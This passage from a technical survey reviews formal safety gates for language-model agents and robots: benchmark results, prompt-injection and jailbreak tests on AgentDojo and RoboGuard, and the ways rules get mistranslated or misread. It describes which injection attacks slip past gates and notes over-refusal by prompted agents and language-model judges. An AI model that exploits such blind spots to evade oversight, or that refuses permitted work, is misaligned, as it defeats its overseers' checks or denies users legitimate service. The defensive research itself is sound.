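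Like any check for contradictions, this one can miss rules that make an action unusable. Suppose one rule requires the next action after a refund to be a confirmation, and another requires it to be an entry in the accounts. The agent takes one action at a time, so these can't both come next. But a session without refunds satisfies both rules, so the check finds nothing wrong. In use, the gate would either refuse every refund or allow one and then refuse everything after it. An author could find the problem by adding "eventually *refund*" as a temporary requirement and running the check again.

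### Results on written procedures

SOPBench is a benchmark with tasks from seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a university. Each task comes with a standard operating procedure and a label that says whether the procedure permits what the customer wants. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per setting with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared four set-ups. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it left undone:

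| Set-up | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 seconds |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

The prompt and the judging model both achieved safety by causing too many refusals. In the hotel setting, the prompted agent completed 30% of the permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them.

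The difference grew with the length of the procedure. With ten or more conditions, the prompted agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks, the agent with the judging model completed 6%, and the agent with ContrAgent again completed all of them. With only one or two conditions, the prompted agent and the agent with the gate both scored 100% on safety, but the prompted agent completed more of the permitted tasks (87% compared with 78%). A company with two simple rules may not gain much from a gate if it uses a good language model.

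There are reasons to be careful with these figures. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, which develops a system of this kind, and ContrAgent's code started from that system. SOPBench also supplies its procedures as trees of conditions, which the researchers could compile into rules, whereas a company usually starts from a manual written in prose.

ContrAgent did less well on recorded sessions than in the live test. Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to 5,435 SOPBench sessions in which agents had done something forbidden, and the rules caught 75% of them. Misread facts explain almost none of the misses, because supplying the most important fact without error raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points. The other misses were violations that no rule covered. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model used in the live test, the rules caught only 55%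 of 95 unsafe sessions.

That is hard to reconcile with 98% safety. The recorded agents probably had the procedure in their prompts, since GPT-5 produced only 14 unsafe sessions in the whole sample. They would then have avoided the simple violations, and those that remained would be mostly difficult ones. If so, a gate may add less to a capable, well-instructed agent than the table suggests. However, for 19 of 23 language models, the rules flagged fewer than 1% of the safe sessions.

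### Results on prompt injection

Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool results. They replayed published sessions from 22 language models instead of running agents, and counted an attack as stopped if the gate would have blocked one of its calls.

The gate blocks a call that changes something if the call's target, such as an email recipient, appears in a tool result but not in the user's message and isn't on the task's list of legitimate targets. With these rules, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. For GPT-4o alone, under the benchmark's main attack, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent would have completed one fewer harmless task.

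The researchers wrote these rules without knowing the attacks. But they took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, so the gate included information about the right answer that a company's gate usually wouldn't. General rules can be much less precise. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites another replay study, on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, in which generic temporal rules fired in 29.3% of harmless runs.

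Xiao and colleagues report a second result, 1.7%, for rules derived from recordings of the attacks. They tested these rules on the same attacks and call the result an in-sample diagnostic. It shows that such rules can describe the known attacks, but it gives no estimate for new ones.

Palumbo and colleagues' gate, FORGE, let through far fewer attacks on AgentDojo than ContrAgent did, but it made the agent fail many more ordinary tasks. The results can't be compared exactly because FORGE ran live and with an extra defence. ContrAgent traces data only by looking for matching values, so unlike FORGE it can miss an address that the language model has rewritten.

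#### What the gate missed

Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it put something harmful in its reply to the user. The remaining 18% led to calls whose arguments were all legitimate values. For example, an attacker could get the agent to pay the right landlord twice, and the account number would be correct both times.

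A third kind of failure appeared on R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent sessions that people had labelled safe or unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Xiao and colleagues write that the sessions it missed followed the correct procedure but were unsafe because of what their content meant. For example, a gate that checks whether an agent asked for consent before sending a letter will still let a cruel letter through.

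### Rules triggered by events

Such rules can also be written without temporal formulas. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule consists of an event, some conditions and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the gate asks the user to confirm. The gate can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider, though in that last case safety again depends on the model.

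The conditions are ordinary Python functions that can examine everything that has happened in the session. An author can write "no refund before an approval", but must write the code that searches for the approval. As with other gates written as ordinary programs, no general method can find conflicts in advance.

In one experiment, a language model controlled a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it over a laptop. AgentSpec let the robot find the laptop but stopped it before it poured, because laptops weren't on a list of things that may get wet. The robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous tasks without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these same hazards, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work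 on hazards that nobody listed.

On harmless tasks, the robot's success rate fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. AgentSpec flagged 333 programs written by coding agents for inspection, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless. In daily use, somebody would have to check all 333.

### Checking a call while the language model writes it

Agent-C, the gate that Kamath and colleagues built, intervenes before the language model has finished producing a call. Its rules follow templates such as "before" and "after". In the camera case, the agent must have found a user by email before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that user. Agent-C checks ownership directly in the order database.

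To test a proposed call, Agent-C combines it with the rules and the session so far into one formula. It then uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the session could satisfy the formula. If Z3 finds one, Agent-C sends the call to the tool. If Z3 finds none or runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call.

How Agent-C handles a rejected call depends on how much access it has to the language model. A language model writes text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If Agent-C has access to these probabilities, it deletes the rejected call, goes back to the point before the tool's name and makes the same choice less likely. Companies such as OpenAI don't give full access to them, so with GPT-5 Agent-C has to discard the whole answer and request a new one. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods with a small language model, Qwen3-8B. On retail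 tasks, the first method raised the success rate from 37% to 42% and needed 40% less output.

Agent-C also checks whether the agent may end the session. If the agent has not yet taken a required action, the session ends with an error. The proof that sessions follow the rules covers only sessions that end without an error.

#### Why the conformance score is always 100%

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. "Conformance" is the share of sessions in which the agent followed the policy. With Agent-C it was 100% for every language model, so the table gives it only for agents without a gate:

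| Agent and tasks | Conformance without a gate | Success without a gate | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

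The 100% conformance score follows from the design of the test. Kamath and colleagues checked each finished trace against the specified policies, and they describe no independent labels. Agent-C had already refused every call that would break its version of those policies, so if the software works, it will score 100% even if the rules don't match what the company wanted. The score does confirm that the program enforced its rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents another gate tested on τ²-bench, states that its compliance figures are the gate's own verdicts; the benchmark scores task completion separately.

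The success rates have a related problem, because a task counts as a success only if the agent also followed the policy. Without a gate, Qwen3-32B broke the retail policy in 62% of its sessions, and all of these count as failures even if the customer got what he asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke it in 7%. If it completed the task in all of those sessions, its completion rate without a gate, ignoring the policy, was about 83.5%, which is higher than the 80.5% with Agent-C. The table therefore shows that agents finish more tasks *within the rules* with Agent-C, which is probably what a company wants, but not that they finish more tasks overall.

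The tests with dishonest customers give somewhat more independent evidence. In 34 extra tasks, a simulated user tried to get something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a stranger's order, and the researchers listed by hand which calls would count as harmful. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful calls in 29% of the retail cases. With Agent-C, none of the agents did. This evidence isn't fully independent either, because a call counts as harmful only if the agent broke the policy.

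Kamath and colleagues also wrote the policies as AgentSpec rules. With Qwen3-32B, conformance was 84% on retail tasks and 79% on airline tasks. AgentSpec's Python functions could in principle query a database as Agent-C does, so these figures may partly reflect how the developers of a competing system wrote the rules. On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded slightly more often with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

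Agent-C's solver and repeated attempts add time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a gate. ContrAgent completes most checks in less than a millisecond, but the τ²-bench rules that Xiao and colleagues wrote leave out everything that depends on the database.

### When a gate helps an agent finish

Gates are justified only if they leave the agent able to do enough useful work. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, while others require it to make a correct change. A gate helps directly with refusal tasks, because they mostly require blocking the forbidden call. It helps with the other tasks only if the agent correctly interprets the gate's refusal and finds a permitted way to continue. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the gate.

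This may be one reason the results vary. FORGE raised average success rates on τ²-bench, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from other gates on the same benchmark.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, looked more closely at how a gate should respond to a violation. They gave seven language models artificial tasks that required up to 50 tool calls in a set order. One version of their gate blocked a wrong call and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The scores below are the average share of the rules that each agent followed, weighted by importance:

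| Language model | No gate | Block and warn | End after repeated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Warnings helped the five agents that had followed the rules least well, but slightly disrupted the other two, which already made few mistakes. Ending the run often did harm, since an agent can't correct itself once it is shut down. Elkoussy and Perez say that they can't yet explain in general when enforcement helps. The agents' tools only did arithmetic, so nothing bad happened when a run stopped halfway. Stopping an agent in real use could make matters worse, for example if it had charged a customer's card but not yet booked the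 seat.

Literal enforcement can also waste effort. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded τ²-bench sessions against 37 rules from the benchmark's policies. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the setting, but no task had four successful attempts that all followed every rule. This was mostly due to one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's successful sessions broke it at least once. When that rule was left out, the share of retail tasks with four successful attempts that followed all the other rules rose from zero to 59%. A live gate enforcing the rule would have interrupted nearly every successful session over something most customers would never notice.

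#### Giving the agent a way forward

A gate that blocks only calls that break a rule doesn't check whether the agent can still finish its task. Suppose a customer wants to exchange one flight for another. The agent cancels the old booking, which is allowed, and then tries to book a new flight at a fare the customer isn't entitled to. The gate correctly blocks the new booking, which leaves the customer without a flight.

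In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small state machine, and each step is a tool call with a condition for taking it. A verification program, Dafny, then checks that every call gets valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it follows the policy.

In one of their plans, the agent looks up a reservation, checks whether the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago, and cancels it if so. The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The plan omits this step, so the verifier rejects it and reports the missing check to the agent before the agent can cancel the reservation.

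A gate still checks each call, because the agent can depart from its plan and the verifier sometimes can't fully approve a plan. When the gate blocks a call, the agent consults the plan for the remaining steps, so it doesn't have to improvise.

On 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria's agents followed the rules every time, which is again what the gate guarantees by design. Their success rates were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's in each test. He and colleagues count a run as successful only if it completes the task and follows the rules, so some of the gain may come from violations by the other agents, which followed the rules in at most 93% of cases. But where the gain is as large as 44 points, the plan itself very likely helped Soteria's agents finish.

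## Rules written and facts judged by language models

The rules in a robot's gate may depend on whether a person is in danger. No field in a command contains that information, so a learned model usually has to judge it. Developers also let language models write the rules, because few people know temporal logic. Both practices reintroduce a learned model into the gate.

### Facts that need judgement

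In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model lists which predicates are true after each step of an AI system, for example "the agent greeted the customer warmly". A program called TRAC then uses these facts to update a temporal-logic formula, much as ContrAgent does, and reports a violation when the formula becomes false.

TRAC comes with a proof that its reports of violations are always right if the labels are perfect. Like the proof about the braking tree, this one covers only the step from the reported facts to the verdict. Suppose a robot's gate blocks all movement while a classifier reports that a person is in danger, and the classifier misses 2% of real dangers. The gate may let the robot move in those cases, and no proof about the rules can lower the classifier's miss rate. An attacker who can't get past the rules can also try to fool the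 classifier.

False alarms add up over a long session. If a labeller wrongly reports a forbidden event in 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, 63% of sessions with 100 steps will contain at least one false violation. TRAC's verdicts are permanent, so Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that resets after each violation and continues.

The division of labour still helps, because language models are worse at keeping track of order than at recognising single events. Alamdari and colleagues had agents deliver packages, cook and do science experiments in simulated worlds, then checked the logs for broken rules. Small language models that only labelled events for TRAC matched or beat the largest models that judged whole logs alone. Giving those judges the correct facts for every step didn't reliably improve their results, so they were probably failing at the temporal reasoning.

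A second test used artificial logs in which event B had to follow event A at some point. Smaller language models began to make mistakes when the two events were about ten steps apart. The best models handled this rule well even over long gaps, but did worse on a more complicated rule.

The facts in all these tests came from text or simple simulations. Recognising danger in a camera image is likely to be much harder.

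### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, go further and have a language model write the rules while the robot is running. Their gate, RoboGuard, protects a wheeled robot whose plans come from another language model. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a designer writes general safety rules in English and describes the robot's commands. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
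2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of regions and objects, with links that show which regions connect and which objects the robot can reach from each.
3. A separate language model applies each general rule to the current map and writes temporal-logic formulas about the robot's commands. If there is a person in region 1, it might write "always not *go to region 1*".
4. A program joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into a state machine.
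5. The program runs the proposed plan through the state machine. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the program rejects the plan and returns the safety formula in its place.

Checking only the final state is enough for a ban like the one in step 3, because no event leads out of the violation state. For example, the plan "go to region 2, go to region 1, go to region 2" still ends in violation.

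The language model that writes the rules never sees the user's request, so a misleading story in that request can fool the planner but not the rule writer.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last stage always provides a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes, where "safe" means that the plan satisfies the generated formulas. They acknowledge that real safety depends on whether those formulas match what the designer would have wanted in that situation.

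If the language model wrote no rules, every plan would count as safe and the theorem would still be true. Something similar happened in a demonstration where a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no restrictions to apply and let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, the language model wrote a rule that kept the robot away. This approach was reasonable, but it worked only because the robot detected the person in time. The researchers say that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, just as a shield needs an accurate environment model.

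#### How well it worked

The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three kinds of simulated surroundings, giving 210 trials per attack method. The planner, which used GPT-4o, refused nearly all direct requests. With prompts designed to get around its safety training, it complied with 92.3% of the harmful requests. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. The figure was 5.2% when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's decisions, map and formulas. The robot completed all the harmless tasks with and without RoboGuard.

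On a real robot, the strongest attack worked in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. Ravichandran and colleagues say this result was better than in simulation because they could create harder situations there. It could also be luck, since a true failure rate of 2.3% would still give a 44% chance of seeing no failures in 35 trials.

Another experiment isolates the effect of the generated rules. In simulated office buildings, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the normal system. The rate rose to 12.8% when the rule writer had to answer without reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its answers were also made more random. In all three cases, the same program checked the plans and the theorem remained true.

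According to the researchers, the rule writer tended to miss rules that involved time or subtle meanings. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The rule writer also has to understand exactly what each command does. The "inspect" command makes the robot drive to the object as well as look at it. A ban on going to region 1 therefore doesn't keep the robot out unless another rule bans inspecting the objects there.

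Even the researchers' own instructions contain a formula that is easy to get wrong. To stop the robot from obstructing a place, they suggest a rule of this form:

always (if *go to the exit*, then eventually not *go to the exit*)

The formula is presumably meant to require the robot to leave the exit again, but the predicate describes the robot's current command, not its position. If the robot drives to the exit and then answers a question, its second command isn't "go to the exit", so the plan satisfies the formula even though the robot is still in the doorway.

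### Analysing rules that don't exist yet

With RoboGuard, people can verify in advance the program that checks the plans, but not the rules that a language model will later write for a building it hasn't seen. They can only test the model on many maps and count its mistakes, as they would with any other learned model. A failure rate of 2.3% is useful statistical evidence, but it doesn't prove that the rules will be correct.

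A solver could still check the new formulas before the robot moves. It could verify that they don't contradict each other, that they leave the robot a way back to its charging station, and that they imply a minimum set of rules written by people, such as a ban on every region that the map marks as hazardous.

A designer could also fix the logic in advance and leave only the facts to the language model. People would write one rule, "for every region, if it is dangerous, never go there", and analyse it before deployment. The language model would only list the dangerous regions on the current map. For simple bans, the robot would have the same restrictions as under RoboGuard. The language model could still overlook the hammer, but it could no longer write a formula with the wrong structure. But the gate could enforce only the kinds of rules that somebody had thought of beforehand.

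### Drafting rules before deployment

Language models can also draft rules in advance, which leaves time to check them. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a shop's written policy into rules for their gate, Agent-C. They tested these rules on ordinary retail tasks with a small agent, Qwen3-8B. The agent followed the rules in every session and succeeded in 42.11% of tasks, the same results as with handwritten rules.

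Agent-C always scores perfectly on compliance, but its success rate is informative. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks, which evidently did little harm. However, the customers in these tasks weren't trying to cheat, so the test might not have shown whether the language model had left out a rule against fraud.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) of the company Sondera worked with a list of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Another research team had programmed 23 of them by hand. The Sondera team had one language model draft rules in Cedar. A program checked the drafts for errors and contradictions, and another language model judged whether they matched the original text. The Sondera team also added some rules from the other team's code.

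They then replayed recorded sessions to see what the rules would have blocked. Among sessions where the agent tried to change a record, the rules intervened in all 99 where someone was trying to manipulate the agent and in 253 of the 259 ordinary ones (98%). The rules therefore barely distinguished ordinary changes from attacks, although Mondl and colleagues present the high rates as a strength.

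The rules may still be faithful to the text. Two of the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing anything. A live agent could have done both after being refused, but a replay can't show that. The experiment measures how much the rules block, but not how many of them are right.

### How often the translation is correct

Researchers measure accuracy directly by comparing the generated formula with the meaning of the original sentence. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) reports near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks but notes that those benchmarks test only the logical structure. The systems struggled when they also had to connect phrases to the objects and actions of a particular environment.

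Part of that task is easy in small systems. *GinSign* (2025) describes a method that picked the right predicate every time when it had only four to seven to choose from. Finding the right arguments, such as the door a sentence refers to, is harder because there are more candidates.

Three studies from 2026 used more demanding tests. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents and checked the formulas by hand. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated random formulas, described them in English and had language models translate them back. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained their own translator on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. The table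 gives the best result in each test:

| Test | Translator | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa, real requirements | GPT-5.2, first attempt | 83% |
| Bayat and colleagues, random formulas | Claude Opus 4.7, with examples | 69% |
| Bayat and colleagues, instructions for a robot | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Quansah and Bonnah, technical requirements | Their own system | 28% |

The percentages aren't comparable. Fifteen requirements is a very small sample, and random formulas can be far more convoluted than anything a company would write. Quansah and Bonnah's translator has only 3 billion parameters and beat the general language models they tested, but the best of those was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. Current language models would probably do better on all four tests.

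The English sentences caused some of the errors. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences that every language model had got wrong and corrected them where necessary. They rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. A company's manual has no original formula to check its sentences against, so nobody can correct them in this way.

Translation accuracy fell as formulas had more nested operators and larger matching state machines. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. A short rule with an exception inside a condition can therefore be riskier to translate than a long list of simple bans.

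The steps after translation were much more reliable. Bayat and colleagues could compute a controller for 97% of the correctly translated robot instructions that their software supported, and every controller met its specification. A controller computed from a wrong formula would meet that formula just as reliably.

### Errors a solver can catch

Amazon's agent service uses a solver to improve rules drafted by a language model. According to AWS, the model translates an administrator's English into Cedar. The service first checks that the rules refer to tools and inputs that exist. It then looks for impossible conditions and for rules that allow or deny everything, and sends any errors back for correction. AWS says this makes the rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

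The loop can find some kinds of error but not others:

| Error | Example | Can an automatic check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | A rule tests an input that the refund tool doesn't have | Yes, by comparing the rule with the list of inputs |
| Impossible condition | The customer's tier must be both Gold and Platinum | Yes |
| Condition that is always true | The order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | Yes |
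| Wrong limit | Refunds up to $5,000 instead of $500 | No |
| Wrong grouping | "If A until B, then C" instead of "A until (if B, then C)" | No |
| Missing ban | The rule gives permission in normal cases but never forbids the exception | No |

The last three errors produce consistent rules. A solver could detect them only by comparing the rule with a correct version, and having a correct version would make the draft unnecessary.

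Quansah and Bonnah found that 8.7% of their translator's wrong formulas were unreadable, 12.3% were contradictory and 7.4% were always true. An automatic check found all of these. The other 71.6%, which made up more than half of all the formulas the translator produced, passed every check but meant something different from the original.

In a sample of 100 of these undetected errors, 41 involved wrong grouping and 28 confused similar operators, such as "until" and "weak until". Confusing operators like these can make a gate record a harmless session as a failure.

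#### An exception that forbids nothing

Newcomb and Ochoa describe a particularly deceptive error. One requirement allows a manual override except under two special conditions, here called E and H. A typical translation was:

always (if *automatic mode* and not *E* and not *H*, then next *override permitted*)

This formula doesn't forbid the override when an exception applies. When *E* is true, the "if" part is false, so a system can permit the override and still satisfy the formula. The error is easy to miss because the formula mentions both exceptions and permits the override when neither applies. The author needed a second part, "always (if *E* or *H*, then not *override permitted*)".

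Only 17% of the attempts at this requirement were correct. Asking the same language model several times would rarely have helped, since four of the six models got it wrong in all five attempts. Comparing drafts from different models wouldn't reliably expose such an error either, because models tend to make the same one.

Whether the translation is wrong also depends on the target language. A temporal-logic formula allows everything it doesn't rule out, but Cedar denies by default. A Cedar rule permitting the override when neither E nor H applies would therefore be correct, provided no other rule permits the override. Cedar's default makes this kind of omission much less dangerous, but it also causes more needless refusals when the language model leaves out a permission.

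Palumbo and colleagues, whose gate FORGE also accepts translated rules, recommend checking that at least one formal rule covers each relevant requirement in the original text. This check finds requirements the language model skipped, but the faulty override formula would pass it because its requirement does have a rule. Finding that error requires someone who knows what the requirement meant and can see that the formula permits something else.

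## Whether people can read and check formal rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic rules as interpretable. Three cited work in the social sciences to support this, and none reported a test in which anyone but the paper's own authors had to interpret the rules. Without such tests, many researchers assume that people can spot errors like the one in the override formula, because formal rules are short and every symbol has an exact meaning.

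### Judging rules for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, ran such a test themselves. They asked 62 adults to judge rules for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it fetches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits and time windows, as in "always, from step 0 to step 30, stay more than one square from red". For each starting position and set of rules, participants chose one of three answers:

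- Every plan that follows the rules wins.
- Some plan that follows the rules loses.
- No plan can follow the rules.

Suppose the rules in a game of capture the flag tell blue to keep away from red and to reach the flag within 20 steps. Blue could do both and then stay where the flag was, because no rule requires it to bring the flag home. Someone who approves a safety gate must likewise decide whether its rules allow anything they don't want.

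Participants answered an average of 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But each plan won with half of the rule sets, so always choosing the first answer would have given an average of 50%, higher than the participants' average.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to how well they judged the rules, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their difficulty.

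Familiarity with formal methods (the field that includes temporal logic and verification) helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.28 with scores. The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, even when they were wrong. However, Siu and colleagues point out that such experts don't often check rules by hand.

Participants usually approved rules under which every plan wins, but they also usually approved rules that allowed a loss. They may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. For a safety gate, wrongly approving a rule that permits harm is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a safe one.

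The experiment was artificial, since most participants were new to formal rules, the game meant nothing to them, and they had no software to help. Siu and colleagues don't claim that engineers would score 45% on a real system, but they conclude that researchers should stop calling formal rules inherently interpretable.

### Working through examples

People might do better if they had to try the rules out. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 people and a similar game. Participants only had to decide whether the rules always led to a win, so a guess was right half the time. One group just judged the rules. The other two first had to draw paths for the player. They had to draw three winning paths that followed the rules before they could answer "always wins", or one losing path before they could answer "can lose". For one of these two groups, software also checked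 whether each path followed the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with software checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Only about 15 people per group remained after some gave up, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. But even 67% would be far too low for approving a safety rule.

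The paths help to explain the errors. One losing path is enough to prove the rules inadequate, but another path could still lose after a participant has drawn three that win. When the rules allowed a loss, participants who wrongly approved them had usually drawn paths that followed the rules correctly, so they understood the rules well enough to follow them but hadn't found a losing path.

One participant had a better strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and then checking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants are better at it than experts in logic. The tendency to approve wasn't significant in their data, so it may depend on the task.

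### Formulas that people misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied smaller formulas. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic and nobody in the audience corrected it. They went on to survey students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

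| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many of them misread the formula "Red until Blue", which requires the blue light to come on at some point and the red light to stay on until then. Half of the 57 students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 showed signs of confusing "until" with "weak until", which allows for blue never coming on.

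Others believed that red has to go off when blue comes on, as "until" would imply in ordinary English. The formula "(Red until Blue) and always Red" means that red is always on and blue comes on at least once, but a reader with this belief will find it contradictory.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". A formula without one applies only to the first step of a trace. For example, if a gate's rule is "if *refund*, then *amount at most $42*" with no "always", the gate checks only the first event of the session. An agent that begins by looking up the order can then refund any amount. The faulty rule is neither contradictory nor always true, so a solver that checks for those faults won't flag it. Readers also mistakenly assume an "always" that isn't there, so a reviewer could easily miss the omission.

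Some errors survive a good deal of training. Asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, 15 students and two researchers in formal methods wrote something like this:

eventually (*Red* and next always not *Red*)

That only requires the red light to be on at least once and eventually stay off. The light could still be on six separate times, so a rule written the same way to prevent a second refund could allow six refunds.

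Greenman and colleagues didn't give participants a realistic setting or expect them to use a solver, and either might have prevented some errors. Their formulas were also far shorter than a real system's rules, which probably makes the results look better. *Right or Wrong* (2024) found a similar difficulty among novices learning to write formal properties. Even in the logic they handled best, which has no temporal operators, only 37% of their submissions were correct. About 15% of the temporal-logic submissions were strictly too permissive, compared with about 7% in simpler logics.

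### Following one decision through a tree

Decision trees have done much better in studies with people, although the participants had an easier task. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a tree, a list of rules and a small neural network. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both easier to understand and use. The researchers had already simplified the network to make the arithmetic bearable. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they said they would have given up.

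*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 34 people and policies for driving on a motorway. Participants calculated the car's acceleration and lane change from a tree, a written description of the same tree, or a network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and much faster with either version of the tree. As in the capture-the-flag experiment, the tree and the text didn't differ significantly. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic improved the results.

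These studies support the claim that people can follow a decision tree, but leave open whether people can judge if the tree is right. In the braking tree from the chapter on verification, an obstacle 8 m away and a speed of 14 m/s lead through two tests to the leaf "accelerate". Almost anyone could find that leaf in a few seconds. But a reader who traces the path perfectly may still approve the tree, because it doesn't show that the car needs 12.25 m to stop.

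A reader can trace a decision in one situation by following a single path through the tree to the answer at its end. To validate the whole tree, the reader has to consider every situation, work out what happens over the following steps, and compare the result with what people want, which isn't in the tree. Checking a hundred situations and finding nothing wrong provides some evidence that the tree is sound, but it may still fail in an important situation that wasn't checked.

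Being able to trace a decision is still useful. After an accident, an investigator can find the rule that allowed the action, which is much harder with a neural network. An operator can also find out which condition caused an unexpected refusal.

### Turning a shield into trees

Shields are an example of rules that a computer can analyse but a person can't read. A computed shield is usually a huge table of the actions allowed in each state. The table for a simulated car on a three-lane road has 232,216 entries and doesn't include reasons for any of them.

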